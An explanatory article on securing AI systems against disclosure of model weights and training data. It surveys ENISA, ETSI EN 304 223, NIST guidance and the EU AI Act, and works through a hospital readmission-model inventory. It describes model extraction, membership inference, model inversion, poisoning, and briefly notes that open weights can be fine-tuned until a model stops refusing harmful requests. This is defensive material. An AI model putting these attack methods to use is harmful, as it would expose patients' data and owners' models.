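# Cybersecurity good practice for AI systems and the security risk of disclosing models and training data

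## What is protected and how it can get out

An AI system is a product or service built around one or more trained models, together with its data, software, interface and users. A bank's fraud detector and a public chatbot are both AI systems. Securing one means preventing outsiders from altering it, stopping it, or learning what its owner wants to keep private. Privacy is harder to protect here than in most software, because a model's ordinary outputs can reveal information about the model and its training data.

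ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), a survey of threats by the EU's cybersecurity agency, distinguishes the security of AI itself from the use of AI to defend networks (smarter firewalls, automatic malware analysis) and from its use by criminals to improve their attacks. It begins with the security of AI itself, on the ground that nobody can rely on an insecure AI system to defend anything else.

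### Models, weights and queries

A model is a mathematical function containing adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training is the process that sets those numbers from examples, the training data. A very small model might estimate the price of a house from its floor area:

*price = w × area + b*

Its two weights are *w* and *b*. To train it, a developer collects records of past sales, and a computer searches for the *w* and *b* that make the gaps between estimated and actual prices as small as possible overall. If the search ends at *w* = 3,000 and *b* = 10,000, the model's estimate for a house of 50 square metres is 160,000. Computing an answer for a new input is called inference. The word also appears in the names of attacks, where it refers to the attacker inferring something. A large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, has billions of weights instead of two, but it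 is also a function plus numbers. Anyone who has the weights and the code can run the model without the owner.

Many owners therefore keep the weights on their own servers and let customers query the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Some APIs return only a label, such as "cat". Others add a confidence score, such as "cat, 95%", which gives an attacker more information.

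Black-box access means being able only to send a model inputs and see its outputs, while white-box access includes its weights and internals. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts an attack as white-box only if the attacker also knows the training data. It calls everything between black-box and white-box gray-box. Under this definition, someone who downloads a model's weights but knows nothing about its training data has gray-box access.

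A customer with only black-box access to the house-price model can gain white-box access by asking two questions. The model returns 160,000 for 50 square metres and 310,000 for 100. Dividing the difference by 50 gives *w*, and subtracting 50*w* from 160,000 then gives *b*. No method this easy works on a network with billions of weights, but every answer still narrows down what the weights could be.

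### From design to disposal

The things worth protecting change over the life of a system. ENISA's life cycle runs from design and development (which include data collection, training, testing and integration) through installation, deployment, operation and maintenance to disposal. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, divides the life cycle into five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life.

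During design, there is little to steal except plans. Data collection brings in raw records, sometimes from the businesses that own them or from data brokers. Cleaning and labelling produce more copies, any of which can be lost. Training produces the model's weights. Deployment puts those weights on the machines that serve users and, for a public service, opens an interface to the public. During maintenance, the operator monitors and patches the system and may retrain it on what users have typed, which adds new personal data. ETSI requires operators to tell users where and how the system will use and store their data.

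Under the same standard, a developer or operator who retires a system must securely delete the applicable data and configuration details, and must involve the data custodian, who controls permissions over the data. However, deleting a dataset does not remove traces of it from any copy of the weights still in use.

Several organisations usually share this work. The developer creates or adapts the model, and the system operator runs it in a service. A hospital that trains a diagnostic model and uses it on its own wards is both developer and operator. Vassilev and colleagues note that with generative AI, different parties often collect the data, train the model, host it and build the application. Each handover exposes sensitive material to people the original owner does not supervise.

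### What AI adds to ordinary security

Security specialists sort harms by the property an attacker damages. Confidentiality means only permitted people can read information. Integrity means nobody has altered the information or the system without permission. Availability means the system works when its users need it. All three apply to any computer. *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (Polemi and Praça, 2023), a later ENISA publication, treats an AI system as one more asset in an organisation's infrastructure, so the lowest of its three layers of practice is ordinary cybersecurity.

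Some evidence supports that order of priorities. Polemi and Praça cite a 2022 survey of 139 practitioners who work with machine learning in industry. Most of the attacks it identified concerned the surrounding infrastructure. Only 2.1% involved evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that the model gets it wrong, and 1.4% involved poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data or the model. These figures are a reason to start with the ordinary defences, but they are a poor guide to how often attackers probe models today, because the survey predates ChatGPT and organisations that do not look for such probing cannot report it.

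Programmers write the rules of ordinary software such as a payroll system, and the data it processes don't change those rules. In machine learning, Polemi and Praça point out, the training data shape the system's behaviour. An attacker who can add training examples can therefore change that behaviour without editing the code. Vassilev and colleagues describe several large campaigns against Gmail's spam filter, in which attackers sent millions of emails, hoping to retrain it to let their later messages through.

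The same dependence on data creates the confidentiality problem. If the house-price model were trained on only two sales, the best line would run exactly through both, and anyone who knew the floor area of one of those houses could use the model to find its sale price. With ten thousand sales, the line reveals almost nothing about any single one. A large neural network can store a few particular training examples in its weights, which researchers call memorisation, while revealing almost nothing about most of the others.

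Access control, the standard remedy for a confidentiality problem, is of limited use against this because the person asking is a permitted user sending permitted queries. Vassilev and colleagues observe that cryptographic methods can hide the data and parameters during training, but that the finished model may still reveal information about both to anyone who can query it. They add that the widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind that modern cryptography often relies on. Most defences are supported by tests, which show only that the attacks that were tried did not work.

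Specialists in attacks on machine learning tend to say "privacy" where other security specialists say "confidentiality", so a "privacy attack" may target a company's model weights and involve no personal data.

A loss of confidentiality can also lead to a loss of integrity. An attacker who has the weights can calculate the model's gradient, which shows how small changes to the input affect the output, and use it to find the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) lists this as a separate threat. Without the weights, an attacker has to search by trial and error or build a substitute model to practise on.

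### What counts as disclosure

ENISA also defines the threat of "model or data disclosure" in that 2021 report, as the possible leakage of all or part of the information about a model. Data disclosure is a leak of the data that the algorithms handle. According to ENISA, it can result from poor access control, a handling error by the project team, or an arrangement in which one organisation owns the data and another owns the model, so the first must hand over sensitive records before training can begin. Model disclosure is a leak of the model's parameter values through human error or through a contract with a third party whose security is too weak.

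ENISA also marks when each threat can arise, using a life cycle of ten stages from data collection to monitoring. Data disclosure can happen at every stage, while model disclosure can happen from the fourth stage, model design, onward because no model exists before then.

ENISA also lists "oracle" attacks, in which an attacker sends a model a series of carefully chosen inputs and studies the outputs. The attacker may want to learn about the model or its training data, or to prepare a more damaging attack. ENISA places these attacks only in the monitoring stage, when the model is live. It explains in a footnote that it lists them separately from disclosure to cover both adequately, and that they could equally be classed as a form of disclosure specific to machine learning.

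Even the 2021 report blurs the boundary between disclosure and oracle attacks. Its example of disclosure is a model whose outputs are so verbose that they reveal its configuration, which is what an oracle attacker looks for. Polemi and Praça define disclosure more clearly, as possible leaks of all or part of the information about the model, "such as its configuration, parameters and training data", but their 2023 list of the main threats to machine learning omits oracle attacks. A security team that relied on that list alone could secure its files and consider disclosure covered without checking what its interface reveals.

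Both definitions also cover only leaks, which leaves out information the owner publishes on purpose. For anyone deciding how to protect a system, it makes more sense to define disclosure as any way in which information about a model or its training data reaches others, whether or not the owner intended it.

Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a security flaw to the people who can fix it. ETSI requires developers and system operators to publish a clear policy for receiving such reports, but this does not require them to reveal weights or data. A report can still contain sensitive data, however. A tester who reports that a certain prompt makes a chatbot output customer records will probably attach some of the records as proof, and the report then needs the same protection as the data.

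### Three routes out

Developers sometimes publish the information themselves. The clearest example is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. The developer gains users and outside scrutiny but gives up control, because it cannot recall the copies. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the choice between releasing weights and offering an API affects which attacks are possible. For instance, someone with the weights can train the model a little further until it stops refusing harmful requests.

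Developers also publish partial information, such as a paper that describes the model's design or a list of the websites that supplied its text. Some of this helps security. ETSI wants developers to record the source of public training data, at minimum the URL of each page and the date of collection, so that they can check whether a reported poisoning attack affected their dataset. It also says that they should share such documentation with downstream operators. The same list would also help an attacker choose which websites to poison.

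Leaks and theft are another route. For example, a hospital might send patient records to an outside firm to train a model. The firm copies them to a test server but forgets to restrict access, and an intruder steals them. ENISA lists the transfer to a third party, the poor management of access rights and the unprotected data in a test environment as weaknesses. Only the reason for the transfer, training a model, is specific to AI.

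The last route is inference from outputs, which involves no break-in or file transfer. Tramèr and colleagues queried several commercial machine-learning services and reconstructed models from the answers. Vassilev and colleagues credit them with the first attacks of this kind on models.

An owner can also expose secret data through the information it publishes. The US Census Bureau publishes tables of totals and keeps individual answers secret. Its large-scale study of whether outsiders could rebuild those answers from the tables led it to adopt differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a result, for the 2020 census. The study did not involve an AI model, but the same risk applies to models because a trained model, like a table of totals, summarizes many people's records.

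### What an attacker may want

Some attackers want a model's weights. They can steal the files (weight theft) or try to recover the model's parameters or behaviour by querying it (model extraction). Vassilev and colleagues note that extraction is often a step towards attacks that need white-box access, which become possible once the attacker has rebuilt the weights.

A commercial rival may not need a model's exact weights, only a different model that does the job equally well. It can get such a model by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Many developers distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation becomes a form of model extraction when the other model's owner forbids it.

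Other attackers want information about individual people. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a particular record, or enough of it to test, finds out whether it was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, an attacker who confirms that someone's record was used learns that the person has the disease.

Attackers who do not already have the training records may try to obtain them through training-data extraction, which means getting a model to reproduce passages or records from its training. Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term for generative models, which an attacker can prompt for text or images. They also note that membership inference can be used in extraction. A model prompted thousands of times produces a lot of plausible text, and the attacker needs a way to tell the memorised passages from the invented ones.

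Model inversion infers sensitive features of the training data from a model's outputs, without recovering exact records. Vassilev and colleagues explain that, against an image classifier, it produces pictures that resemble the training images for a given label but are not copies of any of them. Definitions vary. ETSI defines model inversion as inferring sensitive information about the training data by analysing outputs. Read literally, this would include membership inference, yet the same standard lists the two as separate attacks to plan for. A supplier's assurance that it has "tested for model inversion" therefore means little unless the supplier says what it tried to recover.

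In another attack, property inference, the attacker learns a fact about the training set as a whole, such as the share of records with some sensitive attribute, without exposing any individual. A lender might still have good commercial reasons to hide what fraction of its past customers defaulted.

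## The layers of protection set out in official guidance

Public bodies in Europe, Britain and the United States have published guidance on securing AI systems. The documents overlap heavily but differ in status. Some are advice, some are unfinished drafts, one is a formal European standard, and the EU's AI Act is law. Following each one separately would repeat much of the same work, so it is easier to choose one as the main checklist and use the others to fill its gaps.

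### ENISA's three layers

The 2023 ENISA framework by Polemi and Praça is the most helpful for deciding what to do first. It sorts security practices into three layers. Layer I protects the computing environment that hosts the AI system, layer II adds measures specific to AI, and layer III adds measures specific to the sector.

Layer I consists mostly of risk management, which any large IT department should already be doing. For each of its assets, the organisation estimates what could go wrong, which weaknesses would allow it and how much damage would follow. It then chooses countermeasures, comparing their cost with the risk it is prepared to accept. The risks include fires, power cuts and staff mistakes as well as attacks. For attacks, Polemi and Praça advise asking who would have the means, opportunity and motive. For example, many people would like to know which transactions a bank's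 fraud detector lets through, and any customer has some opportunity to find out. For controls, Polemi and Praça refer readers to existing catalogues such as ISO 27002, an international list that applies to any IT system.

Layer II applies the same process to the AI system itself. A system may keep learning after deployment, which can change its weaknesses, so Polemi and Praça want the risk assessment to continue throughout its life. Their list of controls condenses the mapping of threats to controls in ENISA's 2021 report. To guard against disclosure of a model or its data, they list access control and federated learning, which trains a model on data that stay with their owners. Both protect the data and files, but neither stops an attacker from inferring information from the model's outputs.

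Testing is also harder at this layer. A tester of payroll software can check each payslip against a known correct result, but Polemi and Praça note that nobody knows all of an AI system's expected results in advance, so it is harder to decide whether a test has passed. This makes testing for disclosure difficult, because no one can list everything a chatbot should not disclose.

Layer III covers energy, health, cars and telecommunications, the sectors for which Polemi and Praça found relevant guidelines. In health, they describe how attackers can get into a connected medical device through the device itself, its communication channel, or the software around it. A wireless sensor on a patient's body broadcasts in all directions, so an eavesdropper can pick up the readings sent to the caregiver. For cars, they cite hypothetical scenarios from an earlier ENISA study, including one in which attackers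 hack a manufacturer's servers and send rogue software to vehicles on a large scale. Much of this layer is a list of further reading, and an organisation in another sector, such as banking, will have to look elsewhere for its sector's rules.

### Why the lowest layer comes first

Suppose a company limits each customer to 1,000 queries a day so that nobody can collect enough answers to reconstruct its model. The limit works only if the company can tell its customers apart. If anyone can open an account with a throwaway email address, an attacker with 500 accounts gets 500,000 queries a day. If an administrator's password leaks, the attacker can copy the weights without querying the model.

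Differential privacy has the same weakness. It limits what a finished model reveals about any one patient, but it does not protect the original records, so an intruder who finds them on a test server can read them all.

The sector layer depends on the others too. A hospital can secure its model and servers and still expose patient data if the sensors feeding the model broadcast unencrypted readings.

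Organisations with strong foundations still need the AI layer. Disk encryption, for example, doesn't stop a paying customer from asking a model a million well-chosen questions, which could reveal information about it. Polemi and Praça therefore recommend adding AI security to an organisation's existing practices.

Standards writers have begun to address the boundary between the ordinary computing environment and the model. ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), a technical specification from May, sets a baseline for the platforms on which models are trained and run, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases standard on Securing AI computing platforms* (2026).

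### The ETSI standard

ETSI's baseline requirements, European Standard EN 304 223, are the best candidate for a main checklist because they are finished, cover the whole life cycle and assign each task to someone.

The standard has 13 principles in five phases. The four design principles are to train staff, design for security, evaluate threats and keep humans responsible. The five development principles cover assets, infrastructure, suppliers, documentation and testing. Deployment has one principle, on communicating with users. Maintenance has two, on updates and monitoring, and end of life has one, on disposal. ETSI (2025) counted 72 provisions under these principles in an earlier version, published as a technical specification, and the European Standard has the same number.

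Of those 72 provisions, 57 fall under design and development and only five under deployment. The requirement to defend a public interface against attack falls under development, so a team launching an API will not find it in the deployment chapter, which covers only duties to inform and support users.

ETSI defines five roles, of which developers, system operators and data custodians carry nearly all the duties. The other two, end-users and "affected entities", mostly receive information and protection, although end-users share the duty to protect sensitive data. An organisation's role depends on what it does. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) gives the example of a law firm that combines an openly available language model with confidential casework. If the firm trains the model further on that casework, it becomes a developer because it has adapted the model. It then has to protect the new weights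 itself, since the company that made the original model has never seen the casework.

The verbs matter as much as the roles. In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. An organisation that ignores a "shall" cannot claim to conform to the standard, while one that ignores a "should" still can. By a count of the text, 49 of the 72 provisions contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only "should". The provisions that bear most directly on disclosure are these:

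| Phase | What ETSI asks for | Who is responsible | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Make sure the intended use suits the sensitivity of the training data (5.1.2-5) | Data custodians | Shall |
| Design | Give the AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs (5.1.2-6) | Developers, system operators | Shall |
| Design | Analyse threats and manage risks (5.1.3-1) | Developers, system operators | Shall |
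| Design | Include model inversion and membership inference in that analysis (5.1.3-1) | Developers, system operators | Should |
| Development | Protect training and test data against unauthorised access (5.2.1-4) | Developers, system operators, data custodians, end-users | Shall |
| Development | Put proportionate protections around confidential training data and weights (5.2.1-4.2) | Developers | Shall |
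| Development | Apply controls against attacks through an API open to outsiders (5.2.2-2) | Developers | Shall |
| Development | Keep non-public training data inside the training and development environments (5.2.2-3) | Developers | Shall |
| Development | Check that outputs do not let others reverse engineer the model or its training data (5.2.5-4) | Developers | Should |
| Deployment | Tell users how the system will use and store their data, and who can access them (5.3.1-1) | System operators | Shall |
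| Maintenance | Log system and user actions (5.4.2-1) | System operators | Shall |
| Maintenance | Analyse the logs for anomalies and breaches (5.4.2-2) | System operators | Should |
| End of life | Dispose of data and models securely when ownership passes to someone else (5.5.1-1) | Developers, system operators | Shall |
| End of life | Delete applicable data and configuration details when retiring a system (5.5.1-2) | Developers, system operators | Shall |

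The standard sets stricter requirements for protecting files from theft than for preventing inference from model outputs. Developers must protect confidential weights and training data, but they do not have to test whether the model's answers reveal either. Operators must keep logs but do not have to read them, so an operator could conform to the standard without noticing that an attacker had sent it millions of suspicious queries.

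The provision in the last row also has a gap, because it does not mention weights. The principle's title covers both data and models, so the intention is fairly clear, but an organisation writing its own policy should still name the weights.

The standard names membership inference and model inversion as attacks to plan for, but it does not name model extraction or mention distillation. It comes closest to naming extraction where it uses the phrase "reverse engineer", in the recommendation on testing outputs and the requirement to defend an API. ETSI gives rate limits as an example of a control for the API.

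ETSI's omission of model extraction need not cause harm. It introduces its named attacks with "such as", which leaves the list open, and the same principle refers readers to the 2023 edition of NIST's catalogue of attacks, which covers model extraction. But a busy team may copy only the named examples into its threat analysis, so anyone who offers a valuable model through an API should add model extraction.

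### Guidance from Britain and the United States

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies in other countries published the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* in 2023, two years before the European Standard. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. ETSI cites them under seven of its 13 principles, and some of its headings, such as "Identify, track and protect the assets", are nearly the same as headings in the guidelines.

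The British government then wrote its own code of practice on AI security, and ETSI built on both documents. The government was due to update the code to match ETSI's standard, according to Wired-Gov, a British public-sector news service. The 2023 guidelines remain voluntary advice. They explain more and set fewer duties than the standard, so they suit a manager who wants to understand the reasons for a control. The standard is the better checklist, and it adds an end-of-life phase.

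The American effort is less far along. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). The profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of 106 outcomes that an organisation should aim for, to AI. The draft comments on each outcome from three angles: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI.

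They also give each outcome a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational) for each angle. For securing AI systems, finding out which parts of the business depend on AI is a 1, and including AI risks in the organisation's formal statement of how much risk it accepts is a 2. Feeding cybersecurity risks into the wider management of the enterprise is a 3, with the comment that standard practices apply. That comment appears often, and the draft assumes that the organisation already has a security programme, which is layer I in ENISA's terms.

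NIST took comments on the profile until January 30, 2026 and held three working sessions in April and May. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists some basic issues among the themes of a January meeting, including the need for a consistent AI taxonomy and the stability of the profile over time. In mid-November 2026, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". A first full public draft comes next, so the text is likely to change.

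NIST's second project is a set of control overlays. Each overlay selects and adapts controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, for one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* describes five planned uses: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. The overlays will deal with specific components such as training data, model weights and configuration settings, which would make them more concrete than the profile. So far NIST has released a concept paper, in August 2025, and an annotated outline for predictive models, in January 2026.

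This project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until October 20, 2026. NIST renamed it after an executive order of September 29 required US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Despite the new name, the overlays still concern ordinary AI systems, including simple predictive ones. Documents issued before the change keep their old titles, so it helps to search under both names.

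### What the law requires

None of these documents is binding on a company by itself. A company has to follow EN 304 223 only if a contract or a law requires it. ETSI adopted the standard on December 8, 2025, and national standards bodies had to publish or endorse it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standard by September 30, 2026.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is binding on companies and sets the strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in regulated products. Under Article 15, a high-risk system must have an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout its life and must withstand attempts by outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, its provider must also take measures against poisoning, manipulated inputs and "confidentiality attacks". The last category covers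 attempts to infer training data or model parameters, though the Article does not define an acceptable level of leakage.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the postponement in its July 2026 article "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

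The Act treats the most capable general-purpose models separately. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 already requires the provider of such a model to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, since August 2, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

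The practical meaning of "adequate" is less clear. Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI*, suggest that protection should take into account risks such as accidental leakage of a model, unauthorised release, theft and membership inference. They sit on a group that advises ENISA, but their opinions do not bind the agency.

Conforming to EN 304 223 does not prove compliance with the Act. Under EU law, a provider that follows a "harmonised" standard can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement, but Estonia's catalogue entry for this ETSI standard lists no directive or regulation. Two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are developing the standards that will underpin the Act. ETSI says its standard is positioned to support the Act's cybersecurity provisions, and it has published a mapping between its work and the Act. The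 mapping helps a company prepare but gives no legal protection.

### Choosing and combining

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model and trains it further on its own patients' scans can use most of these documents together. It should first check whether its existing IT security covers the new servers and every copy of the scans. If it has no working security programme, the AI-specific guidance can wait until it has the basics.

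The hospital can next go through the ETSI provisions as both developer and system operator. ETSI's separate implementation guide, *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), includes a hospital chatbot among its worked cases. The hospital's own policy can be stricter than the standard. For patient data, it would be sensible for the policy to make the recommendations on testing outputs and analysing logs mandatory, and to cover model extraction and the deletion of weights as well.

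Sector rules also apply. Polemi and Praça list the EU's guidance on cybersecurity for medical devices, which covers the equipment around the model. Data protection law applies to the scans from the first day, regardless of when the rules for high-risk AI take effect. The hospital can use NIST's priorities to decide what to do first, but it should not treat the draft as final in a contract. A US federal agency would probably build instead on the SP 800-53 controls it already uses, then add the overlays as NIST finishes them.

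### Lists without thresholds

Nearly all of this guidance sets out what organisations should do but not how much is enough. ETSI, for example, requires "proportionate" protection of weights. It also suggests limiting the rate of access but gives no figure, although a limit of 100 queries a day would seriously hamper someone trying to copy a model and a limit of ten million would not. NIST's priorities rank tasks without setting a level for any of them, and Megas and colleagues call choosing the priorities "a subjective exercise".

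Beltrán Pardo and colleagues, who advise ENISA, see the same problem. They want the agency to publish minimum baselines, "quantifiable metrics" for AI security, and benchmarks to measure them. They suggest different baselines for different types of system and organisation. They mention Euro NCAP, which crash-tests cars and publishes the scores, as one model, and say the EU could require a minimum result before a system goes on sale.

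Supporters of the existing approach can reply that conformance testing will make it possible to check whether systems follow the lists. EN 304 223 refers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating systems against its provisions. Wired-Gov described TS 104 216 as still in development in January 2026.

How far this answers the objection depends on the provision. Developers must publish cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file, for the model components they release. An assessor can check that with a yes or a no. An assessor can also confirm that an API has a rate limit and a documented reason for it, but to judge whether the limit is low enough, the test would have to specify an attack and a pass mark.

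Such pass marks are possible for some kinds of leakage. An assessor could run a standard membership-inference attack, set to wrongly flag one non-member in a thousand, and fail the model if the attack correctly identified more than a set share of members. The right share would differ between a film recommender and a model trained on cancer patients, which is a good reason for separate baselines. Any fixed mark would also go out of date as attacks improved. Polemi and Praça warn that evaluation against static requirements can quickly become outdated.

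Retraining makes this worse, because a certificate describes the model as it was when assessed. *AI and Cybersecurity* (Pascu, 2025), a set of slides from an ENISA expert, lists retraining and continuous learning among the challenges for certifying AI. ETSI (2026) addresses this in another specification, TS 104 008, which sets out a method for automated and continuing assessment in place of one-off audits. Automated assessment also makes measurable criteria more necessary, because a program needs something definite to compare its readings with.

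### Evidence of adoption

Polemi and Praça's survey of national authorities responsible for AI or cybersecurity is the best early evidence of how seriously governments took the subject. The 30-question survey received ten responses. Two countries had guidance on security and risk management across the AI life cycle, and one offered organisations a tool for assessing their own AI security. No respondent reported AI-specific cybersecurity metrics for companies to use, or AI-specific requirements for companies to assess risks continuously. Several authorities said they were waiting for the AI Act to guide them. Polemi and Praça concluded that readiness was low.

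The survey is out of date because it predates the final AI Act and the ETSI standard. Its sample is small, and authorities with something to report may have been more likely to answer. It also asked what governments were doing, which is only loosely connected to what companies do.

Formal adoption of the standard has since gone ahead. ETSI consulted the standards bodies of more than 30 European countries before approving it. Estonia's version took effect on December 31, 2025, and Slovenia completed its own in January 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026). Listing in national catalogues was bound to follow ETSI's adoption, so it is weak evidence that anyone uses the standard. In *A world first*, ETSI promises businesses lower compliance costs and easier cooperation across borders but gives no figures, and its example users are types of organisation,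 such as "a mid-size software company", not named organisations.

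## Listing assets and deciding which information needs protection

An organisation can't protect assets it has lost track of, so the work starts with listing them. Assets here means everything in or around the AI system whose exposure could hurt someone. ENISA's 2021 report recommends managing AI systems as assets in the same way as other IT, which involves keeping an inventory, naming an owner for each item and classifying the information it contains. In 2025 ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, published *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach*, which authorities in 18 other countries co-signed. The paper adds the questions of who has access to the system in each phase of its life and whether the model needs to be confidential at all.

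### A hospital's readmission model

An invented example shows how this works. A hospital group wants to predict which patients will need to come back within 30 days of going home. It takes 20,000 past patient records, each with 40 features such as age, length of stay and number of earlier admissions, and trains a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model:

*score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀ + b*

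*risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))*

Each feature *x* has its own weight *w*, and *b* is a constant. The second line turns the score into a probability. A score of 0 gives a risk of 0.5, and a score of −1 gives about 0.27. The group offers the model to ten clinics through an API. A clinic's software sends a patient's 40 values and receives the risk as an unrounded probability.

The model consists of 41 numbers, few enough for a thief to copy out by hand. At eight bytes each, they take up 328 bytes. The training table has 20,000 rows and 41 columns (the features plus whether the patient came back). Its 820,000 values take up about 6.6 megabytes, which fits in an email attachment. Controls that detect unusually large transfers would miss both the model and the table.

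### The inventory

For each asset, the group asks who would want it, how they could reach it, what they could do with it and who would be harmed.

| Asset | Who might want it | How they could reach it | What they could do | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw patient records | Blackmailers, data thieves | A hacked staff account | Sell or expose diagnoses | Patients |
| Training table | Data thieves, curious staff | Test servers, laptops, email | Recognise people by unusual combinations of features | Patients |
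| Weights | A firm with a rival product | The file, or the API's answers | Run the model without paying | Hospital group |
| Settings, such as the risk level that triggers follow-up care | A clinic that wants more follow-up places | Shared configuration files | Enter values that push its patients over the line | Patients elsewhere |
| Code | Intruders | The code repository | Find passwords and the location of data | Patients, hospital group |
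| API logs | Data thieves | The log server, a monitoring supplier | Read the details of clinics' patients | Patients |
| Evaluation results | Journalists, lawyers, rivals | Shared folders, slides | Learn where the model fails, or what happened to a few patients | Hospital group, patients |
| Documentation | Anyone planning an attack | A website or journal article | Learn the 40 features and how the group prepared them | Hospital group, patients |

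Some systems also have a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a language model. The readmission model has none.

The group probably set up the logs as a security measure, but unless it deletes old entries, they will become its largest collection of patient data. If each of the ten clinics scores 20 patients per working day, the logs gain 200 records a day and contain as many records as the training table after 100 working days.

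Evaluation results can reveal information about individuals, even though they are mostly averages. If a report gives the readmission rate for every diagnosis, and only two patients in the test set had a certain rare disease, a rate of 100% reveals that both were readmitted.

Documentation matters because it can help an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues note that many attacks assume the attacker knows how the developer represented the features and has data resembling the training data. Another hospital already has similar patients, so a published feature list would give it much of the remaining information it would need for such an attack.

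To decide how much protection an asset needs, it helps to ask what a recipient could do with it that they cannot do already. They could obviously do a lot with the patient records, but it is less clear what the weights would add. Medical researchers often publish the weights of simple risk models so that other hospitals can check them, and the group might decide to do the same.

### ENISA's weaknesses and controls

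ENISA's 2021 report lists the weaknesses that make disclosure possible and matches each one to a control. It uses ten of its 37 controls for this. Here they are applied to the hospital:

| Weakness | ENISA's control | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor management of access rights | Give each role only the access it needs | Clinics can request scores but cannot open the settings |
| Weak protection of access to model components | Apply the organisation's rules on identity and passwords | Staff who leave lose their logins the same day |
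| Disclosure scenarios nobody has identified | Analyse the risks of the whole application | Staff work through the inventory above |
| No process for keeping components secure | Check regularly for new attacks and audit the system | The group repeats its tests every year |
| Sensitive data unprotected in test environments | Protect test systems according to what they contain | Developers test on invented patients |
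| Sharing of sensitive data for training | Federated learning | Hospitals train together without pooling records |
| A model from which others can retrieve private information | Differential privacy; return less in outputs | The group limits how far one patient can affect the weights |
| Too much information in outputs | Return less; train staff | The API rounds its answers |
| Too much public information about the model | Publish less | The group leaves server names out of its journal article |

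ENISA says risk analysis should cover the attacker's motives, the sensitivity of the data, where the organisation hosts the application, the model's design, and whether anyone plans to share the model. It recommends giving test environments the same protection as live systems unless the organisation has removed the sensitive content.

ENISA includes asset management among its 37 controls but does not map it to disclosure, even though a risk analysis cannot cover assets missing from the inventory. It also maps its control on detecting and responding to incidents to evasion, the threat of altered inputs, but not to disclosure. A team that implemented only the controls mapped to disclosure would therefore have no way to notice a leak. ENISA cautions that the controls specific to machine learning have not been thoroughly validated and that some of them reduce the model's performance.

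### Checking the list against catalogues of attacks

ENISA starts from weaknesses in an organisation, while two American catalogues start from the attacker and are therefore useful for finding scenarios that a team has missed.

Vassilev and colleagues give each attack an identifier. Their index lists four privacy attacks on predictive models like the hospital's: model extraction (NISTAML.031), reconstruction of training data (.032), membership inference (.033) and property inference (.034). For generative models it adds, among others, prompt extraction (.035), leaks from conversations with users (.036) and the compromise of connected resources such as a mailbox (.039). The index lists model extraction only under predictive AI, but the main text covers it for language models too. In June 2025 NIST posted a notice of an error on the index's first page, so it is safer to copy identifiers into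 a risk register from the main text.

MITRE ATLAS is a public knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, run by the American non-profit MITRE. *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*, a page in its sister catalogue MITRE D3FEND, reproduces the most relevant ATLAS entry, which groups membership inference, model inversion and model extraction as ways of getting private information out through ordinary queries. An older copy of ATLAS kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, also describes attackers searching cloud storage and code repositories for training data, configurations and parameters before an attack. For the hospital, this means checking whether a developer ever uploaded a sample of the training table along with the code.

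ATLAS helps in judging how likely an attack is because it gives each technique a maturity level. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. "Feasible" techniques have worked in research, "demonstrated" ones have worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" ones have been used by real attackers in an incident. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS data, lists model extraction as realized (*Extract AI Model*), and membership inference (*Infer Training Data Membership*) and model inversion (*Invert AI Model*) as feasible.

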